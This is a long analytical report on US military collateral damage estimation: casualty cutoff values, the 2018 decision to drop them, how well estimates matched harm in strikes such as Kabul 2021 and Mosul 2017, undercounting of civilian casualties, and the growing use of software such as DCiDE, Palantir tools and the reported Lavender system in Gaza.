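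Below that level, the rules of engagement determine who may approve a strike, based on the result of the estimate and the type of target. In Afghanistan in 2009, according to the Joint Staff, American aircraft and guns followed American rules, while those of other countries followed different ones. A request went to a targeting cell, which completed the estimate, sometimes with help from intelligence agencies in the United States. The staff then briefed a commander, who approved or rejected the strike, and passed the decision on to everyone involved. This process assumes that there is a known target to brief before anyone fires.

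Press reports tend to blur whether the cutoff value counts deaths or casualties, and whether it is set for a command or for a target. McDonell (2017), in an opinion article, calls it a limit on the number of innocent people each command may kill, but in the instruction it is a limit on estimated casualties, which include the injured. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) describes a "non-combatant value" that is zero for a machine gun in the desert and higher for a target in a city. That sounds more like the estimate that is compared with the cutoff value.

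### The values in past campaigns

The rules of engagement that set these values are not generally published, so most of the known figures come from interviews and press reports.

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, gave Defense Daily an account of how the numbers began. On October 7, 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, he was running the cell that operated Predator drones. One of them found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar walking from his house to his car. The air commander tried to order a strike, but a military lawyer in Florida stopped him because four people near Omar might have been civilians. Gersten believed they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and US forces lost him.

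Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree on limits in advance. If the limit was six and there were four bystanders, the commander could go ahead and the lawyers would have no reason to object. This account comes from one participant, who plainly thought the lawyer was wrong. If the account is accurate, fixed limits were first meant to make some strikes easier to approve.

The limit for the invasion of Iraq in 2003 was 30 civilian casualties. Defense Daily traces the term "cutoff value" to 2011, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff had already defined it in the 2009 edition. The value also varied with the target's importance. Gersten said it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden and was typically zero for a low-level commander.

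For much of the Obama administration, the noncombatant casualty cutoff value (NCV) was zero for most targets. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* quotes the equation "NCV = 0" from a military report on a strike at Hatra, in Iraq. The investigators found that the strike had violated that standard. The cutoff limits only the estimated casualties, so a strike with an honest estimate of zero could kill people without exceeding it.

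The limits then rose in the war against the Islamic State (ISIS). In April 2016, The World (2016) relayed a USA Today report, based on six anonymous defense officials, that new rules allowed strikes risking up to 10 civilian deaths in some areas. These areas changed with the time, the location of the targets and the value of destroying them. WCCB Charlotte's *New War Rules Emphasize Need To Avoid Civilian Casualties* gives the same figure from senior defense officials, who said that commanders could accept it only to hit a critical target and that the earlier policy had required an estimate of zero civilian deaths.

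The authority to decide how much risk to civilians was acceptable also moved down the chain of command. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*, the commander of Central Command originally made this decision, but a change let the commander of the anti-ISIS task force or his deputy make it. The coalition's spokesman called the change "incremental". The Washington Times (2017) reports a further change in December 2016, which let lower-level commanders authorize air strikes again.

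Defense Daily dates the relaxation of the zero standard to the end of 2016, but according to the other reports, commanders were accepting up to 10 deaths by April of that year. The most likely explanation is that the rules changed in several steps and in some areas before others.

Even a low cutoff value may not have stopped many strikes. Gersten, the task force's deputy commander for operations and intelligence, described waking the head of Central Command, General Lloyd Austin, at night to ask for authority to accept 15 casualties. Austin told him to do what he thought best, "100 times out of 100". If that is literally true, approval from above was close to automatic. The cutoff may still have had an effect, because an officer who must wake a four-star general will probably not call about a strike he can't defend, and we don't know from Gersten's account how many strikes he never proposed.

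### Why the Pentagon dropped the number

In 2018 the US military stopped using cutoff values and removed them from its doctrine. The change drew little attention at the time. Mike Howard, a Pentagon spokesman, told Defense Daily in 2021 that the department "did not find them to be either effective or useful". Edition C of the instruction reflects the decision.

Some arguments for removing the limit concern the casualty estimate itself. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion and later investigated air strikes for the United Nations, said that the military did not check its estimates against actual deaths. If nobody can trust the estimate, he argued, a limit on it serves little purpose. This objection is serious, but it applies equally when a commander uses the estimate to judge proportionality, and the Pentagon kept the estimate.

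Gersten objected that commanders are responsible for such judgments, train for them their whole careers, and sometimes make them in seconds. He thought a fixed number could not account for the confusion of war. In his experience, everyone went back to the commander's judgment once a strike's expected casualties exceeded the number.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who had directed the air operations center in 2001, criticized the zero standard in particular. He said it went far beyond what the law requires and gave the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. He also warned that if the law forbade any attack expected to kill civilians, fighters would surround themselves with civilians for protection. These arguments apply to a very low cutoff but not to one of 10 or 30.

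On the other side, Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch called the number a "forcing mechanism" because setting one makes leaders discuss, before a campaign, how much harm to civilians they will accept. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, argued that commanders who fight from the air are too far removed from the people below and need an outside check. He also said there was strong evidence that setting the number lower leads to better outcomes for civilians.

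The article does not give that evidence, and the comparison would be hard to make fairly because the limits rose as the fighting moved into cities, where more civilians would probably have died under any limit. Holewinski's argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on the estimate being accurate. Even a crude estimate is useful if it makes a commander call his superior and the superior sometimes says no.

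Some journalists and human rights groups had argued that using a cutoff value was itself a war crime. Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, argues that the charge fails because using the value does not establish the state of mind required for a conviction under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court. Nor could the cutoff value settle whether a particular strike was lawful. Depending on the importance of the target, a strike expected to kill ten people may be lawful and one expected to kill a single person may be disproportionate.

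Garlasco said that "civilian harm mitigation" had replaced the cutoff value. He meant a cycle of training, planning, tracking casualties, investigation and payments to victims, in which each operation provides lessons for the next. This may well protect people better than a number did. But the 2015 edition requires the analyst to compare the total estimate with a cutoff value in the final evaluation at Level 5, and the cycle does not provide one.

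### Who approves strikes now?

It is unclear who could approve which strikes in 2025 and 2026. The latest edition with a fully public approval rule is from 2015, and that rule depends on a value the Pentagon has since dropped. Analysts presumably still estimate casualties, since the Joint Targeting School still teaches casualty analysis. There must be some rule for when the estimate means a higher commander has to approve the strike, but it could be a threshold under another name, a list of sensitive categories or the commander's judgment.

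The official casualty figures for 2025 do not identify who accepted the risk of each strike. The Department of War counts civilian casualties from any weapon that US forces operated. This includes a strike by an American aircraft even if officers from several countries planned it and a foreign controller on the ground guided the munition to the target. The 80 deaths at Ras Isa could therefore have followed a decision by either a regional commander or the Secretary of Defense.

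Anyone who simulates a strike set in 2026 would have to get the current approval rules from the department or invent some. With an invented cutoff value of 3, a strike aimed 19.5 feet from the house in the example needs a higher commander's approval, but the local commander may approve one aimed 20.5 feet away. With a cutoff value of 5, the local commander may approve both.

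## How well have the estimates matched the harm that followed?

Sending a strike up the chain of command because its estimate is 4 instead of 1 makes sense only if strikes with higher estimates hurt more people. One could test this by comparing the estimates for several hundred real strikes with the number of people each strike killed or injured, but no such comparison appears to be public. Larry Lewis, of the research organization CNA, and a co-author wrote in Just Security's *Civilian Casualties* (2018) that nobody had calibrated the procedure with real-world data to test how well it predicts outcomes.

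The available evidence is indirect. It includes some figures on how often planned strikes hurt civilians and much more information about what went wrong when they did.

### Fewer than one operation in a hundred

Law professor Gregory McNeal reports the figures most favorable to the procedure in *Guest Post*, a summary of his research for the website Lawfare. He reports that civilian casualties occurred in less than 1 percent of US Central Command's planned operations that followed the procedure. He attributes 70 percent of those cases to the military's failure to identify the target correctly and 22 percent to weapon malfunctions. In the remaining 8 percent, a commander had knowingly accepted the harm as proportionate.

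If exactly 1 percent of 10,000 such operations hurt civilians, that would be 100 operations. Of these, 70 would involve a misidentified target, 22 a faulty weapon and 8 casualties that the commander expected.

McNeal drew on field interviews, training materials, press accounts, and documents that became public through lawsuits, records requests and WikiLeaks. His summary doesn't give the number of operations or the period they cover, and he called the underlying paper a draft. The wording of the 1 percent figure also varies. *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation* applies it to operations that caused "collateral damage", which would normally include damage to an empty building.

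The three causes add up to 100 percent, which leaves no share for strikes in which the target was correct, the weapon worked and the estimate was too low. Any large sample should include some such strikes, because the tabulated radii allow an almost 10 percent risk of a serious wound at the edge and the casualty estimate leaves out most passers-by. Either there were too few to affect the rounded percentages, or whoever sorted the cases put them under another cause.

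The accuracy of the casualty estimates could be tested only in the 8 percent of cases where someone expected casualties and could have checked how many there were. In the other 92 percent, the analyst had wrongly assumed either that the target was correct or that the weapon would work.

The 1 percent figure may still indicate how accurate estimates of zero were. McNeal writes that in Afghanistan around 2010, a planned strike needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President if analysts expected even one civilian casualty, although some reports said that Central Command's commander could later approve such strikes. Most planned strikes there presumably had an estimate of zero. If so, that estimate was right more than 99 percent of the time.

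A forecaster who predicted zero civilian harm for all the strikes in McNeal's figures, without measuring anything, would have been right just as often. The procedure is also meant to prevent harm by changing the weapon, fuze or aimpoint, but McNeal's figures don't show how much those changes helped, because most targets may have had few civilians near them to begin with.

Confirming a rate this low also requires investigating many strikes carefully. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 strike in 100 harms a civilian, investigators would need to examine 299 randomly chosen strikes and find no civilian harm in any of them (0.99^299 is just under 0.05). The result would mean very little if they missed casualties.

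### How often is the target misidentified?

McNeal's figure of 70 percent is consistent with the footnote in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff say that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. The footnote cites "operational feedback" and McNeal cites Central Command's operations, so both claims may rest on the same cases. If they do, the footnote is not independent evidence for McNeal's figure.

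For an investigation published in The New York Times in December 2021, Azmat Khan obtained more than 1,300 of the military's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties in the air war against the Islamic State, and visited dozens of the strike sites. According to the military's assessments, misidentification played a part in only 4 percent of cases. At the sites Khan visited, it was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. By those figures, strikes on misidentified targets killed or injured more than twice as many people on average as the other strikes did.

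The gap between 4 and 17 percent is easy to understand, because video of a bomb hitting the wrong house looks much like video of one hitting the right house, and the difference may become clear only when someone asks the neighbors who lived there. The gap between 17 and 70 percent is harder to explain. The two figures cover different wars, and McNeal counted only planned operations that followed the procedure. The procedure's precautions should remove many of the other causes of harm, leaving misidentification with a larger share of a smaller total.

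Misidentification therefore seems to be the leading cause of harm in carefully planned strikes. It is also a large cause in a fast air campaign over cities, though perhaps not the largest.

CNA (2024) studied a larger set of incidents, more than 2,000 over two decades, and identified four general types of failure: breakdowns in communication and command, poor understanding of the civilian environment, cognitive bias and false assumptions, and not exploring ways to reduce the harm. None of these is an error in the hazard radius. The last is the closest to the measuring stage of the procedure, because the analyst is supposed to try other weapons, fuzes and aimpoints before accepting a casualty estimate.

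### Kabul, August 29, 2021

On August 26, 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. US forces expected another attack and were looking for a white Toyota Corolla. Three days later they found one and followed it for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization. He and his colleagues loaded water containers into the car, and the people watching mistook the containers for explosives.

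Ahmadi drove home and pulled into a courtyard in a crowded neighborhood. According to US officials at the time, the drone's operators scanned the area and saw one man greet the car. They judged with reasonable certainty that no women, children or other noncombatants would die. A drone then hit the car with a Hellfire missile.

The explosion killed ten people, seven of them children. Nextgov's *After 20 Years of Civilian Drone Strike Deaths* (2022) reports that Ahmadi's brother Emal lost ten members of his family. The Pentagon first called the strike a success and admitted the mistake only on September 17, after journalists had reconstructed Ahmadi's day.

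Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported in November that he had found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in execution, combined with confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. Once the team believed the car was a threat, they read what they saw afterward as support for that belief. The video showed a child near the car about two minutes before launch, which Said thought was easy to miss for someone who wasn't looking for it. He recommended, among other things, that the military review how strike teams check for civilians.

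RAND Corporation researcher Michael McNerney told reporters that the strike suffered from misidentification and confirmation bias (Army Times, *Pentagon's civilian casualty tracking a hot mess*, 2022). He said it fit a pattern in which the military identified lessons but never learned them.

The team misidentified the driver, Ahmadi, as a bomber, and it was also wrong about who was near him. Either mistake would have been enough to kill civilians. Even if Ahmadi had been a bomber, the strike would still have killed nine other people, when the team expected to kill no civilians. A tester who recorded a single cause for each failed run, such as "misidentification", would miss one of the two mistakes.

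No refinement of the casualty formula would have helped, because the estimate is zero when the number of people assumed to be present is zero. A better radius would not have helped either, because the missile hit the car it was aimed at and the family was well within range of the explosion.

### Mosul, March 17, 2017

Even when US forces identify a target correctly, a strike can kill more people than the one in Kabul did. The military's investigation of a strike in west Mosul found 105 civilian deaths, and Lewis and his co-author note that US forces did not know the civilians were there.

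Defense Daily describes the strike using a 2017 report and documents that Central Command later released. Two Islamic State snipers were firing from the second floor of a building within 65 meters of Iraqi soldiers. An aircraft dropped a 558-pound guided bomb with a delayed fuze. The bomb killed the snipers and set off explosives that the Islamic State had planted in the building.

Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. Analysts had studied how civilians used the area and thought it unlikely that any were inside, although some of the information Central Command received before the strike suggested otherwise. The planners did not make even an informal collateral damage estimate just before the strike, because Iraqi soldiers were under threat and the planners believed the building was probably empty. Brigadier General Matthew Isler, who investigated the strike,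 concluded that the general who approved it would have refused if he had known how many people were there.

John Emery, who has written about ethics and algorithms in targeting, told Defense Daily that the United States had killed these people negligently. He argued that the risk to civilians was foreseeable in a battle of this kind and that the planners had assumed there was none. The conflicting information partly supports him. But the Iraqi soldiers were in immediate danger, and according to the documents, the weather and the soldiers' position ruled out weapons such as the Hellfire.

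An estimate might not have prevented the strike anyway. For the two-story house in the earlier example, the estimate would be only 8 even if the analyst counted everyone inside. It would approach 105 only if the analyst knew that a crowd was sheltering there. The planted explosives would not have changed the number, because the procedure leaves out secondary explosions.

The delayed fuze, which protects the neighbors by letting the target's walls absorb fragments, does nothing for civilians inside the target.

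A study comparing estimates with outcomes would have to leave out the Mosul strike, because no estimate was made just before it. McNeal's 1 percent figure has the same limitation, since it covers only planned operations that followed the procedure. One of the deadliest US strikes of that war would therefore not count against the procedure in either the study or McNeal's figure.

Lewis told Defense Daily that strikes on buildings were causing casualties nobody had anticipated when approving the strikes, and that the problem was systematic. The article gives Mosul as an example. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* lists misidentification, undetected civilians, and unexpected weapon effects, such as secondary explosions, as separate causes of civilian casualties. The Mosul strike involved the last two, neither of which clearly fits any of McNeal's three causes.

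### The casualties that nobody counts

To check an estimate, someone has to find out how many people the strike hurt. Congress ordered an independent review of how the Defense Department does this, published as *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022). Researchers from RAND and CNA interviewed more than 80 officials, military planners and staff of nongovernmental organizations. They collected more than 3,000 assessments, investigation files and other strike records, and analyzed a random sample. They finished the review in February 2021, six months before the Kabul strike.

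Lewis and his co-author found that detecting civilian harm is inherently difficult in air campaigns. An overhead camera can show that a building has collapsed but not who is under it. They give the example of a video that shows several civilians dying but not the dozens more buried in the rubble.

The military learns of possible casualties from its own people or from outside sources such as relatives, journalists and monitoring groups. Since about 2014, staff have first checked whether US forces struck at the reported place and time. If so, they gather the available evidence and decide whether the strike "more likely than not" caused civilian casualties. McNerney and colleagues found that officials applied a higher standard in practice and often rejected reports without asking outside sources enough questions. Yet outside reports accounted for 58 percent of the civilian casualties the military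 identified from 2015 to 2017.

McNerney and colleagues give both sides' counts for the battle of Raqqa. *Military Ordered to Overhaul Effort to Prevent Civilian Casualties After Botched Airstrikes* (Tritten, 2022) gives them for two countries in 2019.

| Place and period | US military count | Outside count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raqqa, 2017 | 240 | 774 to 1,600 | McNerney and colleagues |
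| Syria, 2019 | 21 | 490 to 1,118 | Tritten |
| Afghanistan, 2019 | 108 | 559 | Tritten |

The units in the table are uncertain. Tritten calls the 108 "casualties", but they are deaths, because McNerney and colleagues list 108 people killed in Afghanistan that year and another 75 injured. Lewis and his co-author warn that the outside counts may be too high in places. But McNerney called the methods of Airwars, the monitoring group behind the Syrian figures, "very rigorous" and the military's flawed by comparison. He described the Pentagon's casualty figures as "far too low".

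If the military detected only one in five of the operations that hurt civilians, McNeal's recorded rate of 1 percent would mean a true rate of 5 percent. One in five is an illustration, taken from the ratio of deaths in the Afghan row. The military could miss an even larger share of harmful strikes than of deaths, because strikes that kill many people are easier to notice.

### Comparing the estimate with the result

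A separate military instruction, CJCSI 3162.02, covers combat assessment, the process of working out what a strike did. The version of March 8, 2019 requires commanders to have their staff assess collateral damage after a strike, which was previously optional. McNerney and colleagues write that analysts compare the damage they find with the estimate made before the strike. The data for a validation study should therefore have been accumulating since 2019, but none of it seems to be public.

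By definition, this assessment covers damage outside the target's boundary. If the target is a building, as at Mosul, the definition read literally excludes civilians who die inside it. The estimate could then match the assessment exactly, with no harm expected outside the building and none found there. A human analyst who saw a hundred bodies inside would surely report them anyway, but a program that applied the definition as written would not.

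Poor records also make it harder to compare the estimates with the harm that followed. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) describes commands that kept their data on separate spreadsheets. In one case, the damage assessment was on a classified network that the officials reviewing the incident could not use. One officer told the researchers, "Data is missing, but I can't tell you how much."

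Estimates can also be missing, especially the quick ones that air controllers and aircrews make by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say these should be recorded for later review. If they aren't, reviewers can't compare them with the outcome, and the strikes left out of the comparison will tend to be the most hurried.

Formal investigations provide more detail, but the military learns little from them. McNerney and colleagues found that the level of detail varied widely and that the military usually treated each investigation as a separate event. People involved in a strike often never saw the findings, so an analyst might never learn of even a large error in an estimate.

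### Recalibrating against what?

A 2010 Joint Staff study called for checking the estimates against real-world data. Lewis, who had worked on that study, and his co-author repeated the call in 2018. They pointed out that the procedure could overestimate harm as well as underestimate it. If it overestimates harm in some situations, correcting it would let commanders carry out strikes that they now reject for no good reason.

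The military's 2018 review of civilian casualties covered air and artillery strikes from 2015 to 2017 in the Middle East, Afghanistan and Africa, according to the Department of Defense. Its six tasks included examining the accuracy of casualty reports and the use of condolence payments, but not comparing estimates with outcomes. Lewis told Defense Daily in 2021 that this comparison had not been done because nobody in the department was responsible for it and it had no dedicated money.

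The Pentagon disputes that there is a gap. It told Defense Daily that the procedure is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. This may be true without contradicting Lewis. The munitions tests described earlier have improved the radii, but the number of people assumed to be inside an accurate radius can still be badly wrong.

Recalibration could also make the estimates worse if the casualty counts are too low. Suppose 100 strikes each have an estimate of 3 casualties, for an expected total of 300, but the military counts only 60. An analyst who trusts the count will conclude that the estimates are five times too high and cut the casualty factors to a fifth. If the true total was 300, the old estimates were right, and the new ones will predict only a fifth of the casualties.

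Lewis and his co-author reasoned that if casualty counts after strikes are too low, estimates before strikes have presumably been too low as well. The counts and estimates are only loosely connected if, as they say, nobody has used the counts to adjust the procedure. But the counts may well influence commanders, who are likely to trust an estimate of zero if they rarely hear about casualties afterward.

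Checking the estimates against actual harm would require better counts of civilian casualties. In an interview for PBS's *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS*, Lewis suggested combining the military's video and other intelligence with information from outside groups. He said this would improve the counts without the added risk to US forces that the military had objected to.

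### The reforms of 2022 and after

In January 2022, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan for reducing civilian harm. The order called for a center of excellence and for standard ways of collecting and learning from data on civilian harm, according to InterAction's *Civil Society Guidance for the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022). A validation study would need those data. A second RAND review that spring, on the battle of Raqqa, recommended better assessments of potential collateral damage, among other changes, according to Lolita Baldor of the Associated Press.

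The Pentagon published its plan in August 2022 and a department-wide policy on civilian harm in December 2023, and Congress wrote the center into law. In early 2025, news organizations reported that the new leadership was moving to close the center and the Pentagon office that handled the policy. The department still published its casualty figures for 2025, so at least some of the counting continued.

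Those figures are of limited help in judging the estimates. The count for the strike on Ras Isa is 251 civilians killed or injured, but the planners' earlier estimate does not appear to be public. Without it, readers cannot tell whether the procedure predicted close to 251 casualties and someone accepted them, or predicted far fewer, say 5, and failed badly.

### Did the procedure reduce harm?

Marc Garlasco, who studied air strikes in Afghanistan on the ground for Human Rights Watch, said in an interview for PBS's *U.S. Considers Ways to Prevent Civilian Deaths While Battling Afghan Insurgency* that in planned strikes the Air Force had "basically removed civilian casualties as a problem". He is one of the best sources for the procedure's defenders, and his claim carries more weight than a similar one from the Pentagon, because he worked for an organization that criticized US strikes and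 did not depend on the military's counts. However, he later said that the military did not check its estimates against actual deaths.

His finding fits McNeal's 1 percent, and together they make it likely that planned strikes in Afghanistan hurt few civilians. It is harder to say how much the procedure contributed. Planners of a deliberate strike usually have more time to watch the target and can wait until the neighbors have left, which would reduce harm even without a collateral damage estimate.

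The measuring stage probably helps too, because a smaller bomb, or one that explodes underground, should send fewer fragments into the street. Nobody blamed the incidents described here on a radius that was too short. The undercount weakens this evidence somewhat, because the military is likely to miss injuries just outside the radius.

A tester needs to compare estimates with outcomes to learn whether strikes that receive a Low result tend to spare civilians. Some defenders would say this comparison misses the purpose of the law, since proportionality depends on what the attacker reasonably expected, as Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* points out. That argument is a sound defense of a commander, but it is less useful to a tester.

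RAND researchers who reviewed the battle of Raqqa found that the Defense Department had followed its own policies there, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022). They named conditions on the ground and a lack of good intelligence as the main causes of civilian casualties. If they are right, US forces complied with the rules in a battle where, even by the military's own count, 178 civilians died.

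McNeal accepts that the procedure depends on intelligence. In his example, planners know that a bomb will kill everyone in one room and spare everyone in another. If the civilians have moved into the first room, he writes, the bomb's precision will not save them.

McNeal also describes a special operations task force in Afghanistan that noticed civilian casualties were more likely when aircraft supporting ground troops struck compounds. Its commander allowed fewer air strikes on compounds, which dramatically reduced the number of incidents. The international force later adopted the restriction throughout the country. McNeal's 1 percent figure does not cover air support for ground troops.

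## How far has the estimate already been handed to software?

In the strikes described so far, people chose the target and decided to fire. Computers now do much of the measuring between those two decisions. US analysts use software that calculates collateral damage and draws the hazard radii around an aimpoint. Other programs search for civilians near a proposed target or suggest what to strike. Researchers have also designed weapons that would estimate collateral damage themselves and then fire or hold fire, although there is no public sign that US forces have fielded one.

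The uses of software called "AI targeting" differ in how much chance people have to catch a mistake. An analyst can check a program's calculation before anyone acts on it. When a program recommends hundreds of targets, an officer may still approve each one but have little time to examine the basis for the recommendation. If a weapon acts on its own estimate, nobody can check that estimate before the weapon detonates.

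### Software that calculates for an analyst

The main US tool is the Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation tool, or DCiDE. According to a 2019 Air Force document quoted in Defense Daily, the joint community had "mandated use" of it to analyze collateral damage from bombs, missiles and other kinetic weapons.

DCiDE now runs inside a larger program, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine. According to DOT&E, a planner first locates the target on imagery and records its type. A program for weaponeering, meaning the choice of weapon, fuze, aimpoint and delivery, predicts how likely a given weapon is to destroy the target, and another function measures the target's coordinates in three dimensions. DCiDE then estimates the collateral damage and calculates the risk distances for any friendly troops nearby. Finally, DOT&E says, the software produces graphics showing the aimpoint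 and the collateral effects radii to help whoever has the authority to approve the strike.

In fiscal 2025, the munitions-effectiveness group's tools and data supported more than 500 strike packages, each with several pairings of weapon and target. The group also updated DCiDE that year to match edition E of the instruction, so the current rules exist as working code even though outsiders can't read the instruction's text.

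Analysts still have to enter a lot of information. US Central Command told Defense Daily in 2021 that the methodology is not "an algorithm or computer program" and that tools like DCiDE "require direct input from trained analysts". Going by the steps in the 2015 edition, that input has to include the target's outline, the aimpoint, the weapon and fuze, the nearby collateral objects, the type of each structure and the number of people likely to be there. Software can take some of these from a database, but someone has to decide whether the database is accurate.

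According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon was saying by late 2021 that the larger program had made the process "more streamlined and automated". It did not specify which entries analysts no longer make.

Automation prevents arithmetic errors. It helps less with the house near the aimpoint, where a one-foot shift raised the estimate from 1 to 4. A program can measure that distance exactly, but the bomb may still land several meters from the aimpoint.

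Software also makes some errors more serious. If a programmer misreads a step in the casualty formula, every estimate the tool produces will be wrong until someone notices, whereas an analyst's mistake would affect only one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff guard against this by having the Joint Staff's targeting division oversee the development of automated tools, so that the software, training and policy agree. They also require the munitions-effectiveness group to accredit any tool that estimates how well a wall or hill shields a building. Ordinary line-of-sight software can show that a wall is in the way, but it may not reproduce what a particular warhead and fuze do to the wall.

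Analysts who can do the calculation by hand are another safeguard. At the Joint Targeting School, students work through the exercises with worksheets and take both exams before they get a one-hour introduction to automated estimation. That lesson is neither tested on the exam nor required for qualification. A qualified analyst should therefore be able to recognize an absurd answer from the software. But the qualification is little evidence of how well the analyst uses the program that will probably produce most of the estimates on the job.

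No one knows whether DCiDE reduces civilian casualties. The Pentagon told Defense Daily that isolating one tool's effect is generally impractical because so many factors affect civilian harm. Larry Lewis of CNA strongly disagreed and said statistics on the tool's effect were needed because predicted and actual damage had differed.

Lewis was asking only for a comparison of estimates with outcomes, which is easier than crediting DCiDE with a given number of lives saved, a task the Pentagon rightly calls difficult. In fiscal 2023, according to DOT&E, the munitions-effectiveness group automatically collected more than 90,000 "strike products" from three regional commands, partly to help validate its weaponeering tools. Those records could supply the predictions, but the comparison would also need reliable counts of the people hurt.

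### Moving the calculation into the aircraft

Torres-Carrasquillo, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues (2025) report in *Regressionally-Estimated, CDE-Optimized, Integrated Into Launch (RECOIL) Weaponeering* that weaponeering software is unavailable during dynamic targeting, meaning strikes on targets that come up after the planning is done. Such strikes make up most operations for the AC-130 gunship. The team, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, trained machine-learning models to predict how likely a weapon is to have the desired effect on an armored target, so that the crew can decide within seconds how to fire it.

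For the two munitions the researchers tested, the predictions were off by about 4 percentage points on average, which they consider acceptable for use in flight. That average could include some large errors. If 1 prediction in 20 were off by 40 points and the rest by 2, the average would still be about 4. The models predict the effect on the target, not the harm to people nearby. They may reduce that harm indirectly if a crew chooses a smaller missile after learning that it would be enough.

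The Field Artillery Association's *The Emergence of Armed Drones and Today’s Collateral Damage Problem* suggests the simpler aid of drawing the effects radius over a drone's live video, so that the operator could see a pedestrian walk into the circle. This would help with passers-by, whom the casualty estimate usually leaves out, but not with people under a roof.

### Software that looks for civilians

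The radius shows an analyst where civilians would be in danger, and newer programs are designed to determine whether any are there. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes two made by Palantir, a data company with a central role in Maven, the Pentagon's main project for using AI in targeting.

Palantir's Collateral Concern Check searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and other places where civilians might gather. It always searches the global no-strike list. The customer chooses any other data, the radius of the circle and how many times to repeat the check before a strike, so people have to get the settings right. If they set the radius at 50 meters for a weapon with an effects radius of 60 meters, the check will miss a clinic 55 meters away.

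Because the no-strike list can be out of date, Palantir wants to add newer sources, such as phone locations, recent photographs and reports from aid workers. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his team relied on historical census figures, which he thought biased the models.

The company's Target Workbench, which the US Air Force uses, has optional AI that scans such sources for signs of civilians, including people passing through. The user confirms or rejects each detection, and confirmed ones can go into the next check. A Palantir engineer told the magazine that the AI informs the targeting officer and that a human should make the decision.

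Confirming and rejecting detections works best against false alarms. An officer who sees that a "crowd" is a flock of sheep can delete it. If the AI misses a family indoors, no detection appears and the officer has nothing to reject. The officer may even trust an empty screen more than an ordinary lack of information, because it looks like the result of a search.

Army staffs have tried something similar. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) describes a layer of information about civilians that the center built for Maven Smart System, the AI-enabled software in which many commands now keep their shared map of the battlefield. The center also developed an AI assistant, which cut the time one staff needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent during an exercise called Scarlet Dragon.

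At that rate, a check that used to take 100 minutes would take 3. This could matter a lot in a fast campaign, where the realistic alternative may be no check at all. But the report gives no figure for accuracy, so it is unclear whether the staff did the same work faster or did less of it. Software of this kind also needs people to keep its data current, and the center shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to 9 by the end of that September. The department also stopped work on a platform for managing data on civilian harm.

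### From finding civilians to recommending targets

None of these programs, as publicly described, picks a target and attaches a casualty estimate to it. The nearest documented US example is a June 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, an Air Force training squadron tried an AI tool meant to give "real-time recommendations to dynamic targeting teams". The magazine doesn't report whether the recommendations included any estimate of civilian harm.

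The main attraction of software is speed. David Deptula, the retired general who had criticized the zero-casualty standard, said that planners in 2015 told him it could take more than 45 days to get a target in Syria approved, a delay he blamed more on policy than on technology. He also doubted that tools for sparing civilians would help much in a war with China, where there might be thousands of targets a day and the important ones would be in places like deeply buried command posts. An unnamed defense official took the opposite view, telling the magazine that speed makes the risk to civilians much higher and that jamming could send weapons off course into civilian areas.

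Deptula may well be right about the bunkers, but a campaign with thousands of targets a day would also include bridges, rail yards and ports such as Ras Isa.

### Automated estimates and preset limits in Gaza

The most detailed accounts of an army combining machine-generated targets with preset casualty limits come from press investigations of Israel's war in Gaza. These rely heavily on anonymous officers, so the details are uncertain.

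According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a Washington Post investigation found that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used AI tools to generate new targets after exhausting a list compiled before the war. The IDF also reportedly raised the number of civilian casualties it would accept for each high-level Hamas operative from 1 to 15. Lauren Spink, of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, suggested that this further increased civilian casualties.

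The journalist Yuval Abraham gave a harsher account in *'Lavender'* (2024), a +972 Magazine article based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a program called Lavender marked people as suspected militants. Two of them said that in the first weeks of the war the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a *junior* operative, and that on several occasions it accepted more than 100 to kill a senior commander. The two investigations agree fairly well on the number of civilian deaths allowed, but not on the rank of target it applied to.

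Abraham's sources also explained how software estimated the number of civilians in a house. It started with the number of residents before the war and reduced this by the share of the neighborhood's population that seemed to have left. If half the neighborhood had gone, a house with ten residents counted as having five. The officers said that, to save time, the army did not watch each house to find out how many people were inside.

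An average like this could be accurate for a neighborhood but badly wrong for a single house. Families flee together, so the true number is more likely to be zero or ten than five. It can also be much higher. If three displaced families of five have moved in with a family of ten that stayed, the house holds 25 people, but the program counts five. With a limit of 15, the strike would appear to be within the limit when the true number is well over it. The American population density table can fail in the same way when analysts have no observed pattern of life to correct it.

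The IDF rejects much of this. It told reporters that it does not use AI to identify militants and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also says that human analysts make the final decision on each target and that its decisions comply with the law of armed conflict.

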